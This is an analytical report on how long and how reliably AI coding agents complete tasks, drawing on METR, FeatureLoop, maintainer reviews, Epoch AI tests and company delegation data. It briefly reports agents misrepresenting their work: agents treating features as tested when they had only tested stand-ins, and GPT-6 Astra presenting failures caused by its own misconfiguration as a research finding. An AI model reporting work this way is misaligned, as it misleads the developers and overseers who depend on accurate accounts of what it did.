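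If the developer checks each piece and lets the agent retry a wrong one once, a piece fails only when both attempts fail, about 8.6% of the time (0.293 squared). Each piece then succeeds 91.4% of the time, and all four succeed 70% of the time. Retrying the whole 8-hour task once would succeed only 44% of the time, because the agent would have to repeat the parts it had got right.

The 70% figure depends on favorable assumptions. The developer must catch every failure, and the second attempt must start from a clean copy and be independent of the first. The pieces must also add up to the original job, with no extra work to fit them together. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time gives much lower figures:

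| Method | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| One 8-hour attempt | 25% |
| One 8-hour attempt, one retry | 44% |
| Four 2-hour pieces, no checks | 25% |
| Four pieces, perfect checks, one independent retry each | 70% |
| Same, but checks catch only half the failures | 43% |
| Same, with perfect checks, but retries fix only 15% of failures | 32% |

The last row is closer to what Feng and colleagues observed. When an agent failed a stage in FeatureLoop and received an error report, it got everything right within two more tries only 15.4% of the time. Those agents were repairing their own code rather than starting again, so a clean retry might do better. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so many retries would probably fail too.

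The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful for recent models. A more flexible curve (k = 0.6) fits them better, and under it an agent with a 4-hour horizon would complete 35% of 8-hour tasks and 63% of 2-hour tasks. Splitting an 8-hour job into four 2-hour pieces without checks would then lower its chance of success from 35% to 16%, if the pieces were independent. The 16% is probably too low, because the pieces of one job tend to be easy or hard together.

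Splitting a task helps a person who can repair a failed piece more than one who can only ask the agent to try again. In the original example, an average of 1.2 of the four pieces would fail, leaving the person about 2.3 hours of work, measured by task length. If the agent attempted the whole job at once and the person redid it after each failure, the average would be 6 hours. However, splitting requires the person to do four checks instead of one and to know the project well enough to divide the work sensibly.

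### How much correction agents need

FeatureLoop gives a rough idea of how much guidance a multi-stage feature takes. Beyond the opening request, the 12 models needed an average of 2.27 messages with new requirements and 2.35 corrections per task, even though the rules allowed at most two corrections per stage. The corrections raised the success rate, but by much less for the strongest model than for the average one:

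| How the agent got its instructions | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 72.1% |

GPT-6 Astra gained only 3 points from corrections because it did well without them. The weakest model, Hy3, also gained 3 points, but it completed only 36% of tasks even with about four corrections per task. Corrections made the models process and write 47% more text on average, which raises the cost of running them.

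These corrections were better than most users could supply, because a program ran exact tests after each revision and reported what had failed. A real user would have to find the fault first. The program also set the timing of each message, so the counts don't show how often people interrupt agents or approve their plans. The pattern of repeated corrections and failure reports is realistic, however, because it also appears in records of real coding sessions that Feng and colleagues cite.

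Each check needs to cover earlier work as well as the newest piece. In FeatureLoop, 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed a later check. When agents fixed a particular fault, some other requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time. In 57% of the multi-round failures in *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), another test with repeated changes, the agent could solve the same round from a correct starting point, and the share rose above 80% in later rounds. The longer an agent continues without repair, the more of its failures seem to come from the state of its own code.

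Agents often treat their work as checked when it hasn't been properly tested. Feng and colleagues read the records of every failed run and found that in 75.3% of them, the agent had either not tested the feature as a user would use it or had tested a stand-in, such as an internal function that worked while the live program still behaved in the old way. A developer who tries the feature in the live program may find a fault that the agent's own tests can't. Some of this checking could be automated. After studying where errors enter failed runs, Wang and colleagues concluded that most of the faults they found could be addressed by using independent reviewers, fixing requirements at the start, and repeatedly comparing the agent's assumptions with the actual state of the system.

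### Whether specification or capability is the main limit

Trinh and colleagues argue that specification and judgment are now the bottleneck. The models in their test could write the code when they had the facts, but failed when they had to notice that facts were missing. An agent that programs better still won't know about a decision that exists only in a colleague's head. On this view, a company would gain more from better instructions and questions than from a model that writes better code.

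The FeatureLoop results, by contrast, support the view that agents fail even when they have the information they need. Agents with every requirement in writing still failed about 60% of the tasks. When a user supplied new information, agents implemented the new behavior on the first try 77.3% of the time, but some of those successes left earlier requirements unfinished. Agents rarely made a complete repair even after a clear report of a fault.

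Both results depend heavily on how the researchers chose their tasks. Trinh and colleagues kept tasks that models could usually do with full information and almost never without it, so missing information would inevitably be the main cause of failure. FeatureLoop's tasks require several features to work together in an existing project, which agents do poorly. Neither sample shows what share of failures in ordinary work comes from each cause.

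The share of failures caused by missing information probably depends on the length of the task. For a bug fix well below a model's horizon, the agent can usually write the code, so most failures are likely to come from something it wasn't told. A feature that takes several days involves more unstated decisions but also more chances to break earlier work, and a perfect specification would fix only the first problem. As models improve, missing information should account for a growing share of failures on tasks of any given length.

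The two limits also overlap, because noticing a gap in a prompt is a skill that companies can train. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with a reward for each question that uncovered a real gap and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

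## Whether work that passes the tests is good enough to use

Work that passes the tests is often not good enough to use. In a 2026 review, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Most of the rejected fixes needed more than tidying up. The fixes they reviewed were mostly small, and there is very little evidence about code from tasks that take a person days.

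### What automatic scoring misses

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real problems from Python projects, is a typical case of automatic scoring. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. A computer then checks that the agent's changed code passes the tests that failed because of the problem and still passes the tests that passed before.

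Code can pass both sets of tests and still be poor. Suppose the agent at the small invoicing company adds the spreadsheet button, and the tests confirm that the file opens and the totals are right. The agent may still have copied 200 lines of an existing export function instead of reusing it, so someone will have to make the next change to the tax rules in two places. It may have ignored the team's naming conventions and left the button out of the help pages. The download might fail for a customer with 50,000 invoices. And if the customer really wanted a monthly email to their accountant, tests of the button won't show that the agent built the wrong thing.

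### When people review the same code

METR (2025) compared grading by tests with grading by human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Each of the 15 had at least three of the five kinds of fault they looked for.

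Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the result is weaker than it seems. If half of all passing submissions were ready to merge, a random sample of four would include no ready ones about 6% of the time. The faults in the four are more informative. All of them lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other weaknesses, such as verbose or brittle code. One didn't correctly do what the task asked, a failure the maintainers' tests had missed.

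METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a larger sample and real maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, which are all in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 fixes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The tests had passed 265 of the fixes. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a fix came from a person or an AI. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, so the standard was lower than in a real review.

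The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these, so some of the rejections reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR therefore divides each model's score by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score is 50%.

Averaged over the five models, METR's figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of the passing fixes were unfit to merge. The adjustment could be off in either direction. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad fix, and if they sometimes do, the adjusted scores are too high. But maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes from their own projects, which would make the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes too high and the adjusted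 scores too low.

Tests can also reject good work, but this seems to be rarer. When maintainers looked at fixes that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only 1 of 27 problems.

Maintainers rejected fixes for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers found more passing fixes that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 turned many failures into fixes whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as those two but wrote substantially worse code.

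The comparison also favored the human fixes because developers could usually revise them after reviewers commented, while each model got one attempt. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts could resolve many of the complaints about style and project standards. But a single attempt without comments is the right test of whether a model can finish a task from one prompt. The newest model in the review dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

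### Work without an answer key

The closest comparison for the models of late 2026 comes from Epoch AI, which tested six models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and are roughly tied on it. But when people graded their work against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, so their benchmark scores were a poor guide to which of the two did better work.

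In an earlier round in October, each model made one attempt at each of 11 tasks with no human help. The tasks included designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Epoch AI gave each model its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would get. The best models met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every submission if it had come from an employee.

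Models can average 82% without finishing a task because a finished task has to meet every item on its checklist. If a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten items, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. The items that models miss also tend to be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

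The choice of tasks also pushes the result toward zero. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models can do, the models will always look incapable on the tasks that remain.

The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work. People compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best model did at least as well as the professional on only 16.1% of projects. Few of these projects were software, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents in particular.

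### Ten minutes of repair or a fresh start

A rejected change may still save the developer most of the work. If the invoice export includes cancelled invoices, the developer can add a filter in ten minutes. But if the agent built the export on a table that the company updates only once a month, the developer may have to replace most of the code.

The submissions in METR's 2025 comparison mostly fell between these extremes. METR estimated that the four that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to make ready for use, about a third of the time the maintainers spent on the average task, and that each would take at least 15 minutes. The average for all 15 submissions, including those that failed the tests, was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by researchers who could see the human solution, and a developer who first had to find the faults would probably need longer.

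In the 2026 review, maintainers estimated how far each fix had come toward one they would merge. If every fix that was more than 80% of the way there counts as a success, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 35 percentage points to 24. That suggests about a third of the passing fixes they rejected were near misses. Of the human fixes they rejected, about half were near misses. These percentages don't show how long the remaining work would take, since the last fifth of a fix could be a missing paragraph of documentation or a fault that takes an afternoon to find.

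A small mistake can ruin a lot of work. In Epoch AI's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Correcting the limit would be quick, but someone would then have to repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. A reader of the final write-up alone might not notice the mistake.

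### Whether the gap grows with task length

METR also converted the two kinds of score into 50% time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each fix would take a person:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
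| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon measured by tests is more than six times as long as the one measured by maintainers' decisions. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks and the curves extend well beyond most of the data. The second column also seems to use the maintainers' unadjusted decisions. Since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes, a 50% success rate is a stricter standard in that column than in the first.

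If both curves have similar slopes, maintainers would accept a smaller share of the passing work as tasks get longer. METR's two studies fit that pattern. In the 2026 review, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and maintainers would have merged a fair share of the AI's passing attempts. In the 2025 comparison, the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and none of the AI's submissions was ready. But the studies used different projects, reviewers and standards, and the 2025 one tested only one fairly old model, so task length may not explain the difference.

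There seems to be no direct evidence for coding tasks longer than about four hours, because neither study graded them with both tests and reviewers. The gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers is likely to be wider for these tasks, since a larger change gives reviewers more to object to. The gap would matter less for work like MirrorCode's rebuilt programs, where matching the original's output is nearly the whole aim, although anyone maintaining the new code would still care how it was written.

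It is almost as uncertain whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Models' adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work than when tests did, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, scores based on maintainers' judgments rose faster than scores based on tests.

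### Messier tasks

METR's long tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways unrelated to who grades them. Kwa and colleagues listed five differences in their original paper, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. Besides being scored automatically, the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against. They seldom require the agent to economize on a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The environment generally stays the same unless the agent changes it. None of these conditions applies to an engineer repairing a live payment system while colleagues edit the same code.

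Kwa and colleagues turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or longer by how many applied. No task scored above 8. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, though that figure is out of date because the newest models in the comparison came from early 2025. Models also succeeded less often on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict.

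More encouragingly, success on the messier half rose over time at a similar rate to success on the tidier half, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. This is decent evidence that models weren't improving only at tidy puzzles. But it covers a narrow range, because even the messiest tasks had at most half of the 16 factors and could be scored by a computer.

### The case against METR's graph

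Witkin argues that METR's chart of time horizons cannot be fixed and that people should stop drawing conclusions from it. If the messier tasks are more realistic, as METR believes, the low success rate on them should have been the main result. A chart showing that models fail at most realistic tasks would have attracted far less attention.

Witkin's more serious objection concerns the people METR timed. The original analysis had only about three successful attempts for each task in HCAST, the main set of longer tasks. The same people made many of these attempts, and METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. METR also paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more. METR's own maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as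 fast as its contractors, so a "five-hour" task might take an hour for someone who does that job every day.

Witkin argues that such errors probably differ between short and long tasks and so distort the growth rate, though defenders of the chart often say the errors would stretch every task equally and leave the rate unchanged. Expertise may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one, in which case correcting the times would shorten the long tasks most and slow the apparent growth. METR's confidence intervals don't account for these errors, because they treat the human times as fixed. Witkin also found that 11 of the 35 HCAST task families that could be checked had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

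METR did not comment on these arguments before the essay appeared, so its reply here is drawn from its other work. In its original paper, METR concedes that the tasks are unrealistic and that the measurements might be wrong by a factor of ten, but argues that growth would soon make up for this. At the seven-month doubling time it reported then, a tenfold error would delay any given horizon by about two years. At the 3.6 months METR measured in November 2026, the delay would be about one year. The similar trend on messier tasks also supports METR, since it suggests that models' progress doesn't depend on the tidiest tasks in the suite.

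Some of Witkin's points are weaker than they look. Hourly pay gives a contractor little reason to work slowly if another task at the same rate is waiting, and METR's bonuses rewarded speed. The worry about public solutions is reasonable, but when METR removed the public tasks, HCAST accounted for very little of the resulting drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

The objection about unequal errors is harder to dismiss, but the errors would have to be very unequal to eliminate the trend. Suppose METR's listed times are right for one-minute tasks, twice too long for ten-minute tasks, four times too long for 100-minute tasks, and so on. A task listed at 40 hours would then take an experienced person a little under four hours, a discrepancy about as large as the gap between METR's maintainers and its contractors. The doubling time would still lengthen only from 3.6 months to a little over five.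 Witkin's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the hours on the chart, but a much weaker reason to think that models are hardly improving.

A commenter on the essay suggested turning its criticisms into predictions that METR or another group could test. The one about timing would be fairly easy to check, at least for tasks of a few hours. A researcher could pay a random sample of experienced engineers a flat fee to do the same tasks, each working in their own specialty, and see whether completion times fall more for the long tasks than for the short ones.

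## How often agents finish the tasks that AI companies give them

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, with no human help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. METR estimates from its tests that models of the same generation can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, probably at a 50% success rate. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that METR-style estimates are 33 to 41 times too long for real work that has to succeed 80% of the time. Some of the gap between test results and real work is real, but much of it may come from differences in how OpenAI and METR count hours and successes.

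### How OpenAI counts a success

In September 2026, OpenAI described how it measured whether coding agents completed researchers' requests. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the rest by an estimate of how long they would take a person, and left out any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

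These tasks are real work, which is a big advantage over a test suite. But they aren't a random sample of research, because staff chose what to delegate. Dropping uncertain outcomes could also change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, or 32 tasks. The true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

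In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a human had intervened, and reported interventions separately. Humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI also updated its methodology for the November figures. Because of these changes, the success rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

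Counting interventions this way probably understates what agents can do alone, because a researcher may redirect a slow agent to save time even though it would have finished eventually. Nobody can step in during METR's tests, so a slow run that ends well counts as a success. The count may also overstate what agents can do, because the classifier may accept work that a careful reviewer would send back. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

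### Success by task length

OpenAI compared October with March using the updated method:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose by a larger factor for longer tasks. They rose 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' 35% success rate without help on four-to-eight-hour tasks is lower than this might suggest, mostly because OpenAI's description is limited to well-defined tasks and allows human direction. If half of all successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October,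 agents would have finished about 70% of these tasks, with or without help. The true total was probably lower, since agents had improved by then and may have needed help less often.

### Success by kind of work

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

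*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person intervened.

Monitoring a training run differs from working on serving code in ways that probably matter. Monitoring repeats a similar check many times, and a crash or a sudden jump in the model's error is fairly easy to recognize. Serving code has to be correct, run fast on particular hardware, and fit with a large existing system. Monitoring may also look longer than it is. Someone might record a day of monitoring as an eight-hour task even if a person would check the run for only five minutes every hour. METR would not treat a series of separate checks as one long task.

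### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October. Easier tasks could raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

Suppose agents did only the two kinds of work above, and their success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%. A smaller shift of this kind may have happened. OpenAI's September data show that the use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August. However, those data measure the amount of text agents produced rather than the number of tasks, and other kinds of work grew too.

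Researchers also learn which requests tend to work. Someone who has watched an agent fail three times at a certain kind of serving code will probably stop asking for it, and the success rate will go up.

The opposite shift, toward harder tasks, would hide progress, and people do try harder work as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold during the first half of 2026. Most of these users work outside OpenAI, but its researchers probably began delegating harder work too. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this shift, because a well-defined three-hour data conversion delegated in March and a vague three-hour investigation delegated in October would count in the same group.

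It's hard to say which effect was larger. Success at least doubled in both length groups, and the earlier method also showed general improvement across several groups from January to July, so better agents are very likely part of the explanation. OpenAI could separate the causes by giving March's tasks to October's agents, starting from the same versions of the code.

### Google's figures

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google published with its model of that name in October, concludes that AI has not significantly sped up the company's AI research and development from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

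The remaining 12% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's figure is a success rate for tasks that people had already decided to give to an agent, while Google's covers code changes, including many that an engineer might never have tried to delegate. A change also counts as having a human contribution if an engineer corrects one variable name, even though the agent may have done nearly all the work. The 12% is therefore better evidence of how people at Google work than of how often an agent would fail if left alone.

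### Minutes instead of hours

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared a model's 80% horizon for real work with an estimate of the same model's 80% horizon on METR's tests, and gave the ratio between them.

The two October success rates allow a rough estimate of the real-work horizon if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups (the geometric means of their limits) and assume the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is −0.16 for a 46% success rate and −0.62 for 35%, so it falls by 0.46 when the task length doubles.

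Raising the success rate from 46% to 50% raises the log-odds by 0.16, which takes about a third of a halving in task length. This gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, and each halving adds 0.46, so reaching 80% takes about three more halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore about one-eighth of the 50% horizon, or about 16 minutes.

Naam's own central estimate for OpenAI is close to that, at about 12 minutes. The estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. (Both follow from Naam's statement that a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.)

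The METR-style horizons come from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR has measured time horizons for some models that also have an ECI score. An analyst can use the relationship between the two to estimate horizons for newer models. Naam did this in two ways, once for each company's own models and once for the best models available on September 1, 2026:

| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
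|---|---|---|
| Real work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Company's own model, converted from ECI | about 6.6 hours | about 6.2 hours |
| Ratio to real work | 33 | 41 |
| Best models on September 1, converted from ECI | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Ratio to real work | 133 | 177 |

The hours in the second row are the ratios multiplied by the real-work estimates, assuming both comparisons use the same estimates. The essay also gives ratios of 111 and 114 for the *AI 2027* scenario. Those ratios are evidence about one forecast, which could be wrong even if METR's measurements were perfect.

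### Is the ECI conversion reliable?

Naam lists three objections and answers them in an addendum. One is that ECI may not be the best measure. METR's old task suite gave unreliable time horizons above 16 hours, so there is little solid data on how ECI relates to time horizons for the strongest models.

The conversion still gives a plausible result for OpenAI's own model. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a tenth to a fifth of its 50% horizon, as for earlier models, it is 4 to 8 hours, a range that includes Naam's figure of 6.6 hours. Using this range instead of the ECI estimate would give a ratio of 20 to 40, so the conversion probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

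The figure of 26.7 hours for the best models looks much too high. If the horizons kept the same proportions, the 50% horizon would be 130 to 270 hours, which is three to seven times the horizon of one working week that METR's November results suggest for recent models. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore much weaker evidence than the ratios of 33 and 41.

### Is Anthropic far ahead?

Another objection is that Anthropic's agents may do much better at real work than OpenAI's or Google's. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, which makes this hard to check.

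Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Anthropic's 26% could represent better or worse performance than OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all work, while OpenAI's figure is a share of delegated tasks. If staff delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that, agents would have finished 23% of the total. Anthropic's standard is also looser in one respect, since a human may supervise and the agent needs to complete only most of the task. METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past doesn't help compare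 the two figures, because it measures the pace of progress rather than success at delegated work.

Any lead Anthropic has can't explain the ratio of 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's model with OpenAI's own work. It could help explain the ratio of 133, where the best models may have come from another company, but the lead would have to be implausibly long to explain all of it. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 33-fold difference is equivalent to a lead of about 18 months.

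### What if some tasks are impossible?

Researchers sometimes ask for things that no agent could deliver. The data may not exist, the agent may lack permission to use a machine, or the idea may not work. METR checks that nearly all its tasks are possible, but nobody does this for everyday requests.

Impossible tasks lower the estimated horizon most at high success rates. If more than 20% of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. If only 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's groups were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 54% and 41% of the possible ones. The curve through those points has an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, compared with 16 minutes when all tasks are counted.

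The table shows how this and other changes would affect the rough estimate from October's data. The last column compares each 80% horizon with Naam's 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own model:

| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published success rates | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 15% of tasks are impossible | 3 hours 31 minutes | 34 minutes | 12 |
| 30% of tasks are impossible | 5 hours 39 minutes | 78 minutes | 5 |
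| Agents would have finished another 10% of tasks if nobody had intervened | 4 hours 8 minutes | 28 minutes | 14 |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours is 32%, not 35% | 2 hours 21 minutes | 28 minutes | 14 |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours is 38%, not 35% | 2 hours 1 minute | 7 minutes | 61 |

The share of impossible tasks is a guess. Thirty percent seems high for requests that skilled researchers make about their own projects, but 10 or 15% wouldn't be surprising. At 10 or 15%, impossible tasks would explain a factor of about two, leaving most of the gap unexplained.

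A more basic problem is that the curve extends far below the task lengths that the two groups cover, so small changes in the data have a large effect. In the last two rows, changing one success rate by three percentage points moves the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to either 28 or 7. Success rates for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better basis for an 80% horizon than extrapolation from tasks of several hours.

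Grouping the tasks is probably a smaller source of error. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested a method that used only overall success rates instead of results on individual tasks. On METR's own suite, the horizons from this method differed from the originals by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. But METR knew how long those tasks took people, whereas OpenAI's human times are estimates.

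### Whose hours does OpenAI count?

The 50% horizons are more reliable to compare, because both of OpenAI's success rates are close to 50%. The 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours on real work and about 40 hours on METR's tests, or about 18 times as long.

METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled newcomer to the project. OpenAI's estimates could refer to the time its own researcher would need. If so, and if newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as METR's contractors did, 2.2 hours corresponds to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. The gap could then shrink to less than four, or disappear.

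An AI that reads a request and estimates how long "a person" would take may well assume a competent professional with ordinary knowledge of the code, who knows it better than METR's newcomer but less well than the researcher who wrote it. Uncertainty about what kind of person the AI assumes may be the largest single uncertainty in the comparison. OpenAI could reduce it by asking some researchers to time themselves on tasks before they delegate similar ones.

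### How much other differences could explain

The kind of task could matter as much as everything else combined. On the October curve, the difference within one company between 79% success at monitoring and 25% at serving code is equivalent to a 39-fold difference in task length, which is about as large as the difference between Naam's real work and METR's tests. This assumes that the two kinds of task have similar lengths, which they may not.

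Missing context also lowers success on tasks of any length. When Pu and colleagues removed details from software tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate over three attempts fell from 88% to 69%. On METR's typical curves of success against task length, a drop that large corresponds to making the tasks four to eight times longer. Ordinary requests usually leave out less than those experiments did, and OpenAI's researchers can answer an agent's questions, although an answer might count as an intervention.

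Stricter standards may have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about a sixth as long when maintainers judged its fixes as when they were graded by tests. Applying the full reduction to OpenAI's data would be wrong, because a classifier that checks for a successful outcome may be more lenient than a maintainer deciding whether to merge code.

These factors overlap, so multiplying them would count some failures twice. For example, a task can fail because the prompt omits a house rule, and a reviewer can reject the same work for breaking that rule. Even so, moderate values can produce a gap close to 33. If insiders are five times as fast as newcomers, impossible tasks account for a factor of two, and missing context and stricter standards together account for a factor of three, the product is 30.

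So the data support the narrower claim that people shouldn't read METR's hours as the length of task they can hand to an agent at work, but not Naam's stronger claim that METR's chart is wrong as a measurement. METR had already warned against reading its hours that way, and Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Naam also credits METR with understanding the gap and working to improve its tests.

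Forecasters are more at fault if they treated the two kinds of hours as the same. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Even if it is, a forecast of real work based on it could be off by a factor of ten or more.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap widens every month, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates did. If so, adjusting a forecast by a fixed factor would not be enough.

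Applying the earlier calculation to March's success rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had risen to 2 hours 13 minutes, but the 80% horizon only to 16 minutes, as Naam's argument predicts. However, a three-point error in one success rate can change the 80% horizon by a factor of two or more, so this is very weak evidence that reliability has stalled.

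The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's tests, it would have risen 3.8-fold. Agents therefore seem to have improved more slowly on real work than on METR's tests, but the difference is small enough that a change in what researchers delegated could explain it.

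## How task length limits the time saved

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves about 21% of the human time if instructing it and checking its work take a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. At a 35% success rate, it saves 10%. Longer tasks offer more hours to save, but agents fail at them more often, so the saving per task is greatest near the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The gain over a whole job is smaller because people still do some of the work themselves. Most of these figures come from illustrative arithmetic, since few people have measured the quantities involved.

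### The break-even success rate

Suppose a task takes h hours by hand. Delegating it takes s hours to write the instruction and r hours to check the result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The expected human time is:

s + r + (1 − p)h

This is less than h, so that delegation saves time, when:

p > (s + r)/h

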